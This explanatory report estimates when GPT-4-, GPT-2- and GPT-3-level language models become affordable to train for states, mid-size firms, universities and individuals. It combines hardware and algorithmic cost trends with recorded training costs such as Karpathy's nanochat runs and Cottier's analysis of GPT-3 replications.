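# When past frontier AI models become affordable to train, by type of actor

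## How falling costs are turned into a year of affordability

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a fixed level of ability falls every year, because chips deliver more computation per dollar and researchers find methods that reach the same result with less computation. A model that only one company could afford when it came out therefore becomes affordable for other firms, later for universities, and perhaps eventually for individuals with a few thousand dollars to spend. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate when each of these steps will happen.

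A common test case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Estimates of its training cost range from about $40 million to more than $100 million. GPT-4 is now a past frontier model, meaning that it was among the most capable models when it came out but newer ones have overtaken it. The question is when a state, a mid-size firm, a university or a single person could afford to train a GPT-4-level model from scratch. Such a model matches the original GPT-4 on broad benchmarks (standard tests across many subjects), whatever its size or design. The cost counted here covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, and excludes experiments, failed runs and salaries.

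### Compute and what a dollar buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a study for the think tank CNAS, uses an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware. The 90% interval runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the upper end is more than three times the lower.

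Hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and forecasters express its growth as a doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* puts the doubling time at 2.1 years for graphics processors (GPUs) used for machine learning and 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Scharre gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.91 years for the machine-learning figure. A newer Epoch AI series, which weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, shows performance per dollar rising about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, which means it doubled every 1.7 years.

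The rest of the decline comes from better methods. The algorithmic halving time is how long these methods take to halve the compute needed for the same performance. Researchers can't look it up in a price list, so they have to infer it from models that have already been trained, and the inference is much less certain than any of the hardware figures.

### How researchers estimate an algorithmic halving time

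Scharre's algorithmic rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered published results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested some models themselves, and kept about 231 that had all the information they needed. All the models had scores on the same few bodies of English text, drawn from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They measured performance by loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next in a text it has not seen.

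The analysis starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula that links loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text:

L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Larger models and more text each lower the loss, with diminishing returns. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the law also relates compute to performance. Ho and colleagues dropped the constant E from most versions because their data gave a poor estimate of it and it made no practical difference to the result.

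To account for progress over time, the paper replaces model size N and training text D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. A 2022 model is treated as a larger 2016 model trained on more text, and the statistical fit determines both increases. The doubling time of effective training text is the scaling exponent divided by the yearly rate of progress, times the natural logarithm of 2. With the fitted values of 0.040 and 0.036, this is about nine months. For model size, the values are 0.068 and 0.004, and the doubling time is about twelve years. Compute is proportional to the product of model size and training text, so their growth rates add. On these rounded numbers, effective compute doubles in roughly 8.7 months, which is also the halving time for the compute needed to reach a given performance. The paper's median estimate is 8.4 months.

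The split between text and size is too uncertain to read much into. Neither yearly rate is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. Fits with a higher rate for one have a lower rate for the other, and only the total is reasonably stable.

Even the total is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months around the halving time of 8.4 months. Better methods alone might therefore cut the compute needed by a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3 a year, with 2.7 as the central figure. Ho and colleagues also tried around 90 variants of the model, and pooling the ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. As a cruder check that didn't use the scaling law, they looked at how much compute later models had used to match an older one. The halving time was 5.9 months with GPT-2 as the reference, 6.9 with DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 with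 Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

The estimate is uncertain partly because data before 2017 are sparse and test procedures differ between papers. More fundamentally, developers improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two lowered the loss. The estimate also covers only how well newly trained models predict text. It leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and prompting a model to reason in steps, which can raise scores on the kind of benchmark that defines a GPT-4-level model.

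Extrapolation is the most important concern for affordability forecasts. The central trend implies that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They caution that some innovations help only in large training runs, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) has since measured much smaller gains at small scales. A forecast that the cost of training GPT-4 will fall from tens of millions of dollars to a thousand extends the trend toward larger gains and smaller training runs, where there is the least evidence for it.

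### From two rates to a waiting time

Suppose hardware price-performance doubles every H years and the algorithmic halving time is A years. Hardware by itself halves the cost of a given model 1/H times a year, and better methods halve it 1/A times a year. The two savings multiply (half the operations, each at half the price, makes a quarter of the cost), so the halvings add up. Cost therefore halves (1/H + 1/A) times a year. A model that costs C today reaches a budget of B after log₂(C / B) halvings, which gives the wait:

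years until affordable = log₂(C / B) ÷ (1/H + 1/A)

With H at 2.1 years and A at 0.7 years (8.4 months), cost halves about 1.9 times a year, or once every 6.3 months. Better methods account for three quarters of those halvings. The same capability becomes 3.7 times cheaper each year, and this number is the annual cost factor.

One recorded price decline gives a rough check. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A 200-fold fall in four years is one halving every 6.3 months. The close match is partly luck, since training an image classifier is a different and far smaller task than training a language model, but the example shows that costs have fallen this fast before.

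The simplest published use of the formula appears in an appendix. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, were concerned with people who download a finished model and cheaply retrain it for harmful ends. They anticipated an objection: if algorithms improve fast enough, anyone will soon be able to train such a model from scratch, and downloads will make little difference. Their answer was a calculation. Take $100 million as the cost of GPT-4, let the cost halve every nine months, and solve for the number of months t at which it reaches $1,000:

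0.5^(t/9) × 10⁸ = 10³

For an individual with $1,000 to train a model equal to GPT-4, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes about 16.6 halvings. At nine months per halving, that would happen about 12.5 years after GPT-4's release, in the second half of 2035. Chan and colleagues thought a delay of that length could be extremely useful for building up defences, such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

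The nine-month halving time comes from a study of computer vision algorithms, and the calculation leaves out gains from cheaper hardware. Including those gains, with a hardware doubling time of 2.1 years, raises the rate from 1.33 to 1.81 halvings a year. This shortens the wait from about 12.5 years to 9.2 and moves the date to 2032.

The uncertainty in the algorithmic rate has a larger effect on the forecast. With hardware held at 2.1 years, the interval that Ho and colleagues give for language models implies a wait of 5.3 to 12.6 years for the same $1,000 run. Any single year quoted from this formula is therefore one point in a range more than seven years wide, and that range does not account for doubt about whether the trend will last.

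### What GPT-4 cost, and who could pay

The formula also needs a starting cost. Published figures for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 2.5, and much of the difference comes from what they count.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final run cost $40 million. For hardware, it counts only the value that the chips, servers and networking equipment lost during the run, assuming a loss of about 28% a year, and it then adds the cost of electricity. Scharre uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate of $50 million, with a 90% interval of $30 million to $90 million. The *AI Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, estimates $78 million by multiplying the hours of chip time by what a cloud company would have charged to rent the chips. Cottier and colleagues find that this rental method gives results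 about twice as high as theirs on average, and they regard it as an overestimate for developers who own their hardware or have private deals with a cloud provider.

The highest figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who put the cost of GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). His remark was vague and may well cover more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware for the whole development of GPT-4, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $90 million before salaries, so a total above $100 million is about what one would expect for the whole project.

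Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times their $40 million estimate for the training run. The lower figure assumes that the owner goes on using the chips for other work, so a buyer with only $40 million in 2023 could not have trained GPT-4 in its own data centre. Universities and individuals would mostly rent, so the $78 million cloud estimate is probably the fairest starting point for them, even if it overstates what OpenAI paid.

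On the other side of the sum stand the budgets. Four actor classes cover the range, each with a working budget for one final training run:

| Actor class | Budget for one final training run |
|---|---|
| State | $100 million or more |
| Mid-size firm | $1 million to $100 million |
| University | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Individual | $1,000 to $10,000 |

The limits are a working convention for comparison. They do not come from the forecasts or measure what any particular university or firm can raise. We left a gap between $10,000 and $100,000 because a run in that range costs more than most individuals would spend and less than a funded laboratory could raise.

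By every estimate except Altman's, at least the firms at the top of the mid-size class could afford GPT-4's final training run from the day of its release, provided they could rent the chips. Actors with smaller budgets must wait for costs to fall. The table gives the number of halvings needed to bring each starting cost down to each budget.

| Budget | From $40 million | From $50 million | From $100 million |
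|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (top of the university class) | 5.3 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| $100,000 (bottom of the university class) | 8.6 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| $10,000 (top of the individual class) | 12.0 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| $1,000 (bottom of the individual class) | 15.3 | 15.6 | 16.6 |

Doubling the starting cost adds one halving, whatever the budget. At one halving every 6.3 months, starting from $100 million instead of $40 million delays affordability by about eight months, or by a year at the slower pace of Chan and colleagues. The choice of budget within a class matters more, since a tenfold difference equals 3.3 halvings, or about 21 months at the faster pace. Scharre makes the same point about projections of rising costs, where an error in the starting figure stays the same size but an error in the rate compounds every year. A better measurement of the algorithmic halving time would therefore help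 a forecaster more than a better estimate of what GPT-4 cost.

The answer also depends on the starting date. Scharre counts from 2022, when OpenAI finished training the model, but others might count from its release the following March. The difference can shift the answer by as much as the choice between $50 million and $100 million does.

### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

So far the formula has followed one buyer at a time. Pilz and colleagues ask what happens when every buyer benefits from the same falling costs. Their model has two steps. Hardware price-performance turns an investment in dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns those operations into performance, by which they mean something directly measurable such as loss. Written as functions, with i for the investment and p for the performance,

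p = f_a( f_h(i) )

where f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. Both functions improve with time. On a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, the whole curve moves up and to the left.

The movement to the left is the access effect. Reaching a given performance takes a smaller investment, so more actors can do it. The affordability formula quantifies this effect. The movement upward is the performance effect, which means that a given investment buys higher performance. This is true for the richest actor as well as the poorest.

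Pilz and colleagues describe how falling costs affect three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier forward. Secondary actors, such as a small AI developer or a big company that builds AI into its products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. At first, none of them can train a model with some new ability, which the paper labels Capability X. As costs fall, large investors become able to train such a model first, then secondary actors, and finally compute-limited actors, by which time the large investors have moved on to better models.

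Falling training costs do not shorten a company's lead over a university if both budgets stay fixed. Suppose the company spends $100 million on a run, the university spends $1 million, and costs fall by a factor of 3.7 a year. After a year, the university's budget buys what $3.7 million did before, and the company's buys what $370 million did. The ratio is still 100 to 1, so the university remains about three and a half years behind, able to match the model the company trained that much earlier.

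Cottier and colleagues find that the cost of the final training run for the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At the rate of decline used above, costs take about eight months to fall by that factor, so each year's leading models take about eight months longer to reach a given budget than the previous year's. Pilz and colleagues expect higher spending to widen the gap, at least in the near future, and add that leading developers increasingly keep their better methods to themselves.

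Other factors work against the leaders. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending barely improves them. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller actors catch up. Steeply diminishing returns would have much the same effect. But a leader with a smaller technical margin may still keep its customers through habit or scale, and in contests such as securities trading or litigation, a very small margin can be worth a great deal. Whether falling costs help smaller actors catch up depends on how close a task is to its ceiling, which the model does not specify.

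The forecasting model assumes that anyone with the money has enough training data and the skill to run thousands of chips together, so the forecast year is too early for an inexperienced buyer. It also assumes that actors have only the models they train themselves. In practice, a developer can sell access to its model over the internet or publish the parameters for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, which lets small actors use a model years before they could afford to train it.

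Heim and Pilz's summary of their work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, uses the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's first use of a capability and the point when many poorer groups can reproduce it. They want governments and leading companies to use this period to test new models for dangerous abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. The affordability formula gives the length of the period for each budget, but the period can end immediately if the parameters of an equally capable model are published.

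## GPT-2: from $43,000 to under $100

GPT-2 has the longest cost record of any past frontier language model, and it is the clearest case of one that an individual can now afford to train. OpenAI trained the full version, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, in early 2019. The run took a week (168 hours) on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which rented for $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

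These figures come from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduces. They assume list prices, so OpenAI may have paid less. 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* described the length of the original run as unknown, so the total is also uncertain, and some estimates are closer to $50,000. Either sum was too much for an individual but well within a university's budget.

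### The cost record

Karpathy has since matched GPT-2 with two free programs he wrote. In July 2024 he used llm.c, written in the low-level languages C and CUDA, to train a model of the same size in 24 hours on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The server rented for $28 an hour, so the run cost $672, already below the lower limit of the individual class. In January 2026 he used nanochat, which covers every stage of making a small chatbot, to beat GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on the same kind of server. By then the server rented for about $24 an hour, so the run cost about $73.

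Karpathy also keeps a public leaderboard for the fastest nanochat run that beats GPT-2. The last entry in RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), a project summary dated 21 June, is a 1.65-hour run from 14 March. At $24 an hour, that run costs about $40.

| Date | Program | Time | Rent per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | OpenAI's original | 168 hours | $256 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 24 hours | $28 | $672 |
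| October 2025 | nanochat, early version | about 12 hours | $24 | about $300 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours | $24 | $73 |
| 5 February 2026 | nanochat | 2.76 hours | $24 | $66 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 2.02 hours | $24 | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | 1.65 hours | $24 | $40 |

Some published prices are lower. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) gives $20 in May 2024 for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For the full model, GitHub's *nanochat* page gives about $15 for the two-hour run on "spot" servers, which are cheaper because the cloud company can take them back at any time.

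### What counts as matching GPT-2

The nanochat models differ from GPT-2 in design and training text, so they match it only in their test results. The comparison uses the CORE score, an average over 22 tests that comes from DCLM, a research project on training data. The tests include school science questions and sentence completion. Each result is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. Karpathy compares talking to a model at this level to talking to a kindergartener.

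A run qualifies for the leaderboard if it beats both GPT-2's CORE score and the current best time. The January and 4 March runs beat GPT-2's score only narrowly, scoring 0.2585 and 0.2571. Contributors must also report the model's loss because the CORE score is noisy, according to a guide to the leaderboard on Mintlify. The recorded time excludes the time the program spends testing the model, so the actual cost is slightly higher than the table suggests.

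The llm.c run of 2024 met a different standard. Karpathy compared its accuracy with GPT-2's on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and cautioned that his evaluations were not comprehensive, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). Hans Gundlach, who worked on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, writes in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the run's training text, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, may suit HellaSwag especially well. The $672 may therefore be too high or too low as the price of matching GPT-2's CORE score. As a result, the total price decline from 2019 to 2026 is more reliable than the separate declines before and after 2024.

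### How fast the cost fell

From $43,000 to $73 is a fall of about 590 times in seven years. The annual cost factor is the seventh root of that number:

(43,000 / 73)^(1/7) ≈ 2.5

The cost of a GPT-2-level model therefore halved about every nine months. This rate changes little with a different starting or ending cost. Starting from $50,000 still gives a 2.5x drop per year, and ending with the $40 run of March 2026 gives 2.7x.

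This rate is well below the 3.7x a year implied by the central estimates of progress in hardware and language-model algorithms. At that pace, training a GPT-2-level model would have cost less than $5 by January 2026. The observed rate matches the same hardware trend combined with the slow end of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for algorithmic progress.

The decline also sped up. The cost fell 64-fold in the nearly five and a half years to July 2024, or about 2.2x a year. It fell another 9.2-fold by January 2026, little more than a year and a half later, or roughly 4x a year.

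The early version of nanochat suggests that this is not a lasting acceleration. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that this version needed about 12 hours to slightly outperform GPT-2. The cost had thus only about halved in the fifteen months since llm.c, and it then fell fourfold in less than four months. Many of the late improvements came from modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. Karpathy was largely using improvements that other people had already found, so the fourfold rate partly reflects when he started working on the problem.

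### Cheaper computation or better methods

The saving after July 2024 is the easiest to break down by cause, because both runs used eight H100 chips. The rental price fell by a factor of 1.2 and the training time by a factor of 7.9, so almost all the saving came from better methods, software and data. Most of it came from using fewer operations. The llm.c run trained a model with 1.56 billion parameters on just under 30 billion tokens (word fragments), which took about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The January run needed 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 6.5 times fewer.

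Gundlach estimates that between 2019 and 2024, cheaper hardware cut the training cost by a factor of about 10 and fewer operations cut it by a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of about 2.25 for fuller use of the chips. The last two figures are uncertain because OpenAI did not publish how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Gundlach assumes ten passes but says the true number could be three times higher or lower.

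The hardware figure is probably too high. It is based on Nvidia's rating of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, which applies to 16-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros. Ordinary training does not use that shortcut, and without it the rating is about half as high. At the lower rating and $3 per chip-hour, a dollar bought about 6.3 times as much computing capacity in January 2026 as in 2019. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gets almost the same number in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* by extending Epoch AI's hardware trend of 30% a year over seven years.

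If cheaper computing capacity accounts for a factor of 6.3, or 1.3x a year, then methods, data and fuller use of the chips account for the remaining factor of about 94, or 1.9x a year. This split does not depend on how much text GPT-2 was trained on. Gundlach's separate analysis of the contest for the smallest GPT-2 found similar rates of 1.6x a year with model size and data fixed, and about 2.2x when better data and better use of data are included.

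Splitting the factor of 94 any further involves guesswork. Byrnes suggests factors of 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware and 8 for better data, but only as a plausibility check. Data may well account for a large share. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas Karpathy used pages selected for their educational value, and the CORE tests measure knowledge and reasoning. The run of 4 March 2026 is further evidence for the effect of data. Its listed change was a switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, and it took 27% less time than the previous record.

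### The contribution of AI agents

AI agents found the changes behind the two most recent improvements on the leaderboard. Karpathy ran an agent for about two days on a smaller, 12-layer nanochat model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20 that lowered the loss, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Together, these changes cut the time the 24-layer model needed to beat GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The 1.65-hour record also used changes the agent had found, Apidog reports.

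Together, these changes made training about 1.2 times cheaper, while the total cost has fallen more than 1,000-fold since 2019. AI agents therefore explain very little of the decline so far, though they did their part within weeks.

Results from the contest for the smallest GPT-2 are similar. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the 77 records set by March 2026. Four were credited jointly to an AI agent and a human, and METR judged the ideas behind all four shallow to moderate in depth, much like other recent entries. Later, a system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to AI Engineer (2026).

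### What the price leaves out

The $73 covers only the rent for one successful run. A Reddit user, StartledWatermelon, commented that Karpathy's earlier $672 figure valued his own time at zero dollars an hour, and that he had reproduced the model without repeating the research behind it. METR (2026), which studied the contest for the smallest GPT-2, estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 69 such improvements and about $170,000 of labour, four times the cost of OpenAI's original run.

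Karpathy had other free help. The company Hugging Face provided the datasets, the cloud provider Lambda gave computing time for development, and contributors to modded-nanogpt supplied ideas and code.

None of this raises the price of repeating the run today, since the program and the text are free to download. But it limits how far GPT-2's record applies to other models. GPT-2 became this cheap for outsiders because volunteers spent years improving a recipe and published all of it. A model without a public recipe would take longer to become affordable to the same buyers, even if the leading companies' own costs fell just as fast.

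The low price also depends on renting data-centre chips. One hobbyist trained Hugging Face's *nanochat-d24-base-champion*, a nanochat model, for about 465 hours on a single home graphics card. The January run, whose model also had 24 layers, took 3.04 hours on eight rented H100 chips. Renting on a larger budget can produce a much stronger model. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person trained in 43 hours on eight newer Nvidia chips. Its score of 0.384 is far above GPT-2's, which shows the performance effect on an individual's budget.

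### Why GPT-4 may follow a different rate

The January run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is nearly half a million times larger. Some of the savings on tiny models will not carry over to models that large. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest for the smallest GPT-2, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to work on larger models. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes what may be an extreme case, a record that cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints from retrieved statistics about short word sequences. A large model probably learns most of these patterns anyway, so the hints should save it much less time.

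The nanochat leaderboard's rules offer some protection against narrow tricks by requiring that a change work for models of different depths. At least one idea from the smaller contest has been used at the frontier scale. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, first appeared in that contest, and the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it for those models.

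Part of the fall in GPT-2's training cost also came from using chips more fully, a gain that can't be repeated. If Gundlach's assumption of ten passes through the training text is right, OpenAI's 2019 run used only about 12% of its chips' rated capacity. The January 2026 run used about 50%, so even perfect software could only double that. GPT-4's developers presumably started with better-tuned software than GPT-2's did, which leaves less to gain from this source. But some methods save a larger share of computation in large models than in small ones, and these could make the cost of GPT-4-level training fall faster than 2.5x a year.

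## GPT-3: a forecast of how many organisations would replicate it

OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, some 7,000 times as much as the nanochat run that beat GPT-2 in January 2026. At that scale, the cost record covers only a few company projects. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, gives the fullest account of them. Cottier, who later led the work on frontier training costs described earlier, estimated what it took to build a model like GPT-3, listed who had done so, and forecast how many more developers would do it by August 2024. That date has passed, so the forecast can now be checked.

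### What the original and the replication cost

In May 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, a model of the same size as GPT-3 that it had built as a replication. Cottier's estimates for the two projects, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total computing, with experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
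| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The estimates of total project cost are less reliable than those for the final runs. They rely on Cottier's estimate, based on intuition and one expert's opinion, that a whole project uses about three times as much computing as its final run (90% interval two to five times). A researcher at an AI company told Cottier that a team learning to build such a model from scratch might need ten times as much computing for its investigations as for the final run. A first-time developer with only enough money for the final run therefore couldn't complete the project.

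Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from hardware. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, rated at 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used A100s, which are rated at 312 trillion and rented for about the same price when Cottier compared them. In a later comment, Cottier said that Meta seems to have used 47% of its chips' rated capacity and OpenAI only 21%. Together, the faster chips and higher utilisation account for a factor of about 5.6.

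OPT-175B may not have matched GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as a replication if its scores differed from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks, and OPT-175B only just qualified, scoring about 2% lower on average across 14 of them. After readers objected that the model was noticeably worse at useful tasks, Cottier wrote that in hindsight it probably should not have counted as a successful replication. The $1.7 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of repeating a run of GPT-3's size in 2022, but probably too low for reaching GPT-3's ability in the same way.

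### The saving from the Chinchilla scaling law

There was already a cheaper way. In March 2022, DeepMind published a new scaling law along with a model called Chinchilla. It implied that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. With the published constants, the law is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. GPT-3's values give a loss of about 2.0025. Many other pairs of N and D give the same loss, and Cottier looked for the pair that needs the least compute, using the 6 × N × D rule. The answer was a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens of text. Training it takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 used.

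Cottier estimated the cost of that run at $0.29 million (90% interval $0.12 million to $0.78 million) for a developer with its own chips and $0.96 million ($0.38 million to $2.6 million) for one renting at the full cloud price. The two figures differ because Cottier assumed that owning chips costs 30% as much as renting them. In theory, these costs moved a GPT-3-level model from the mid-size firm class into the university class by the end of 2022.

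Cottier was less confident in these figures than in the earlier ones, partly because models with the same loss can perform differently on particular tests. In September 2022 MosaicML, a start-up that sold training software and computing time, advertised "GPT-3 quality" for about $450,000. In *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Li explained that "quality" meant the loss that the Chinchilla law predicted. Their recipe was to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 610 billion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same compute as in Cottier's estimate. MosaicML had not yet finished training the model.

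The finished model, MPT-30B, came out in June 2023. MosaicML trained it on 1.05 trillion tokens, which took 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.7 times the compute in the offer. *MPT-30B*, from Databricks, which later bought MosaicML, reports that the model beat GPT-3's published results on six of nine tests with 60% of GPT-3's compute. MosaicML's chief executive, Naveen Rao, put the training cost at $700,000, according to VentureBeat's *MosaicML challenges OpenAI with its new open source language model*. That may be the company's own cost. A customer would have paid about $900,000 for the same run, at MosaicML's price of $2.50 an hour for an A100 chip and with 46% of the chips' capacity in use.

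MPT-30B confirms that a GPT-3-level model could by then be trained for under $1 million, but it leaves the full threefold saving unconfirmed because MosaicML didn't report whether the smaller recipe would have been enough.

### How experience substitutes for money

Two teams can pay very different amounts for the same model. Cottier described the difference with a formula for the total computing budget B:

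B = K × Q × c × D / U

Q is the compute of the final run, and c is the cloud price of one operation on a chip working at full capacity. K is how many times larger the whole project is than its final run. D, which earlier stood for training text, is now the fraction of the cloud price that the team pays. U is the fraction of the chips' capacity that the team uses. For GPT-3's original compute on A100 chips at Google's 2022 price, Q × c is about $816,000.

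A skilled team wastes fewer runs, which lowers K, and keeps its chips busier, which raises U. The best teams also tend to work at companies that own their chips, which lowers D. Cottier worked through three cases, and the last column applies the formula to each:

| Team | K | D | U | Total computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI lab | 2 | 0.30 | 50% | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with $10 million in capital and four experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 40% | $2.9 million |
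| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 0.63 | 30% | $8.6 million |

Allowing for uncertainty, Cottier concluded that a total of about $2 million (90% interval $0.5 million to $5 million) was enough for only the top three to seven labs to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million), four people could do it if they had two years of full-time experience between them with models of at least a billion parameters. Cottier was 70% confident that these conclusions were roughly right, but noted that in practice the use of chip capacity does not rise steadily with experience. All three cases use GPT-3's original recipe. With the Chinchilla saving, the less experienced team would need around $3 million.

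The main obstacle was finding the people rather than paying their salaries. Rethink Priorities estimates that an average project of this kind spent 16 times as much on computing as on labour, with an interval of 3 to 81 times. As computing costs fall, labour becomes a larger share of the total cost. In one of Cottier's examples, ten engineers on $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for six months, which is more than the $290,000 cost of the training run on owned chips.

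There is good evidence that the talent barrier was already weakening. The main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, told Cottier that a lack of computing power had held the team back more than a lack of talent. Free software such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM handled much of the work of spreading a model over many chips, and EleutherAI saved roughly a month by copying training settings that OpenAI had published. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's biology model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

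A firm with money but no specialists could buy computing time from MosaicML, along with much of what counts as talent in the formula. Venigalla and Li describe a MosaicML system that detects when a run crashes or its loss suddenly jumps, and restarts it from the last good copy. Databricks' *MPT-7B*, about a smaller model in the same series, says customers could use 40% to 60% of their chips' capacity without such jumps ruining the run. Cottier had known of only one developer, Google, that reached 50%.

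### Who had built one by 2022

Cottier defined a GPT-3-like model as a "dense" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, trained to predict text with at least 10²³ FLOP and a suitable amount of text. A search up to September 2022 found 13 such models, including GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known one came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with such a company. No university, state laboratory, very small company or independent group was known to have built one alone.

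Universities and states did take part as partners. French state agencies contributed computing worth more than $3 million to BLOOM, a model published in 2022, but the company Hugging Face led the work. Tsinghua University developed GLM-130B, and the start-up Zhipu.AI paid for the computing. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 on chips lent by the cloud company CoreWeave, but its best model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was clearly weaker than GPT-3. AI21 Labs in Israel, which had raised about $34.5 million, was one of the smallest companies to succeed.

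These results fit the actor classes. A final training run cost between $1.7 million and $12 million, which a mid-size firm could afford, and the organisations that did one were mid-size and larger firms. Only about ten developers trained such a model, though Cottier guessed that at least thousands of companies and most states had enough money to do so. Google could probably have trained one before OpenAI did, yet it took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 because its researchers had focused less on scaling up language models. DeepMind was more interested in scaling and took seven months. The year a model becomes affordable to an actor is therefore the earliest that actor might build it, and the actual date may be much later.

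### The forecast for August 2024

Cottier's forecast started from those ten or so developers. The Chinchilla scaling law had cut the training cost to about a third. Cottier reasoned that about ten times as many organisations could then afford the model, because a few organisations hold most of the capital and many hold a little. That meant about 100 more developers by August 2024 if talent were no obstacle. Cottier lowered the number to 20 after adjusting for talent by intuition.

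Both steps are rough. A threefold price cut would bring in ten times as many buyers only if the number of organisations able to pay grew with about the square of the fall in cost, and Cottier offered no data for that. The calculation also left out any further fall in prices during the two years, which would have raised the estimate.

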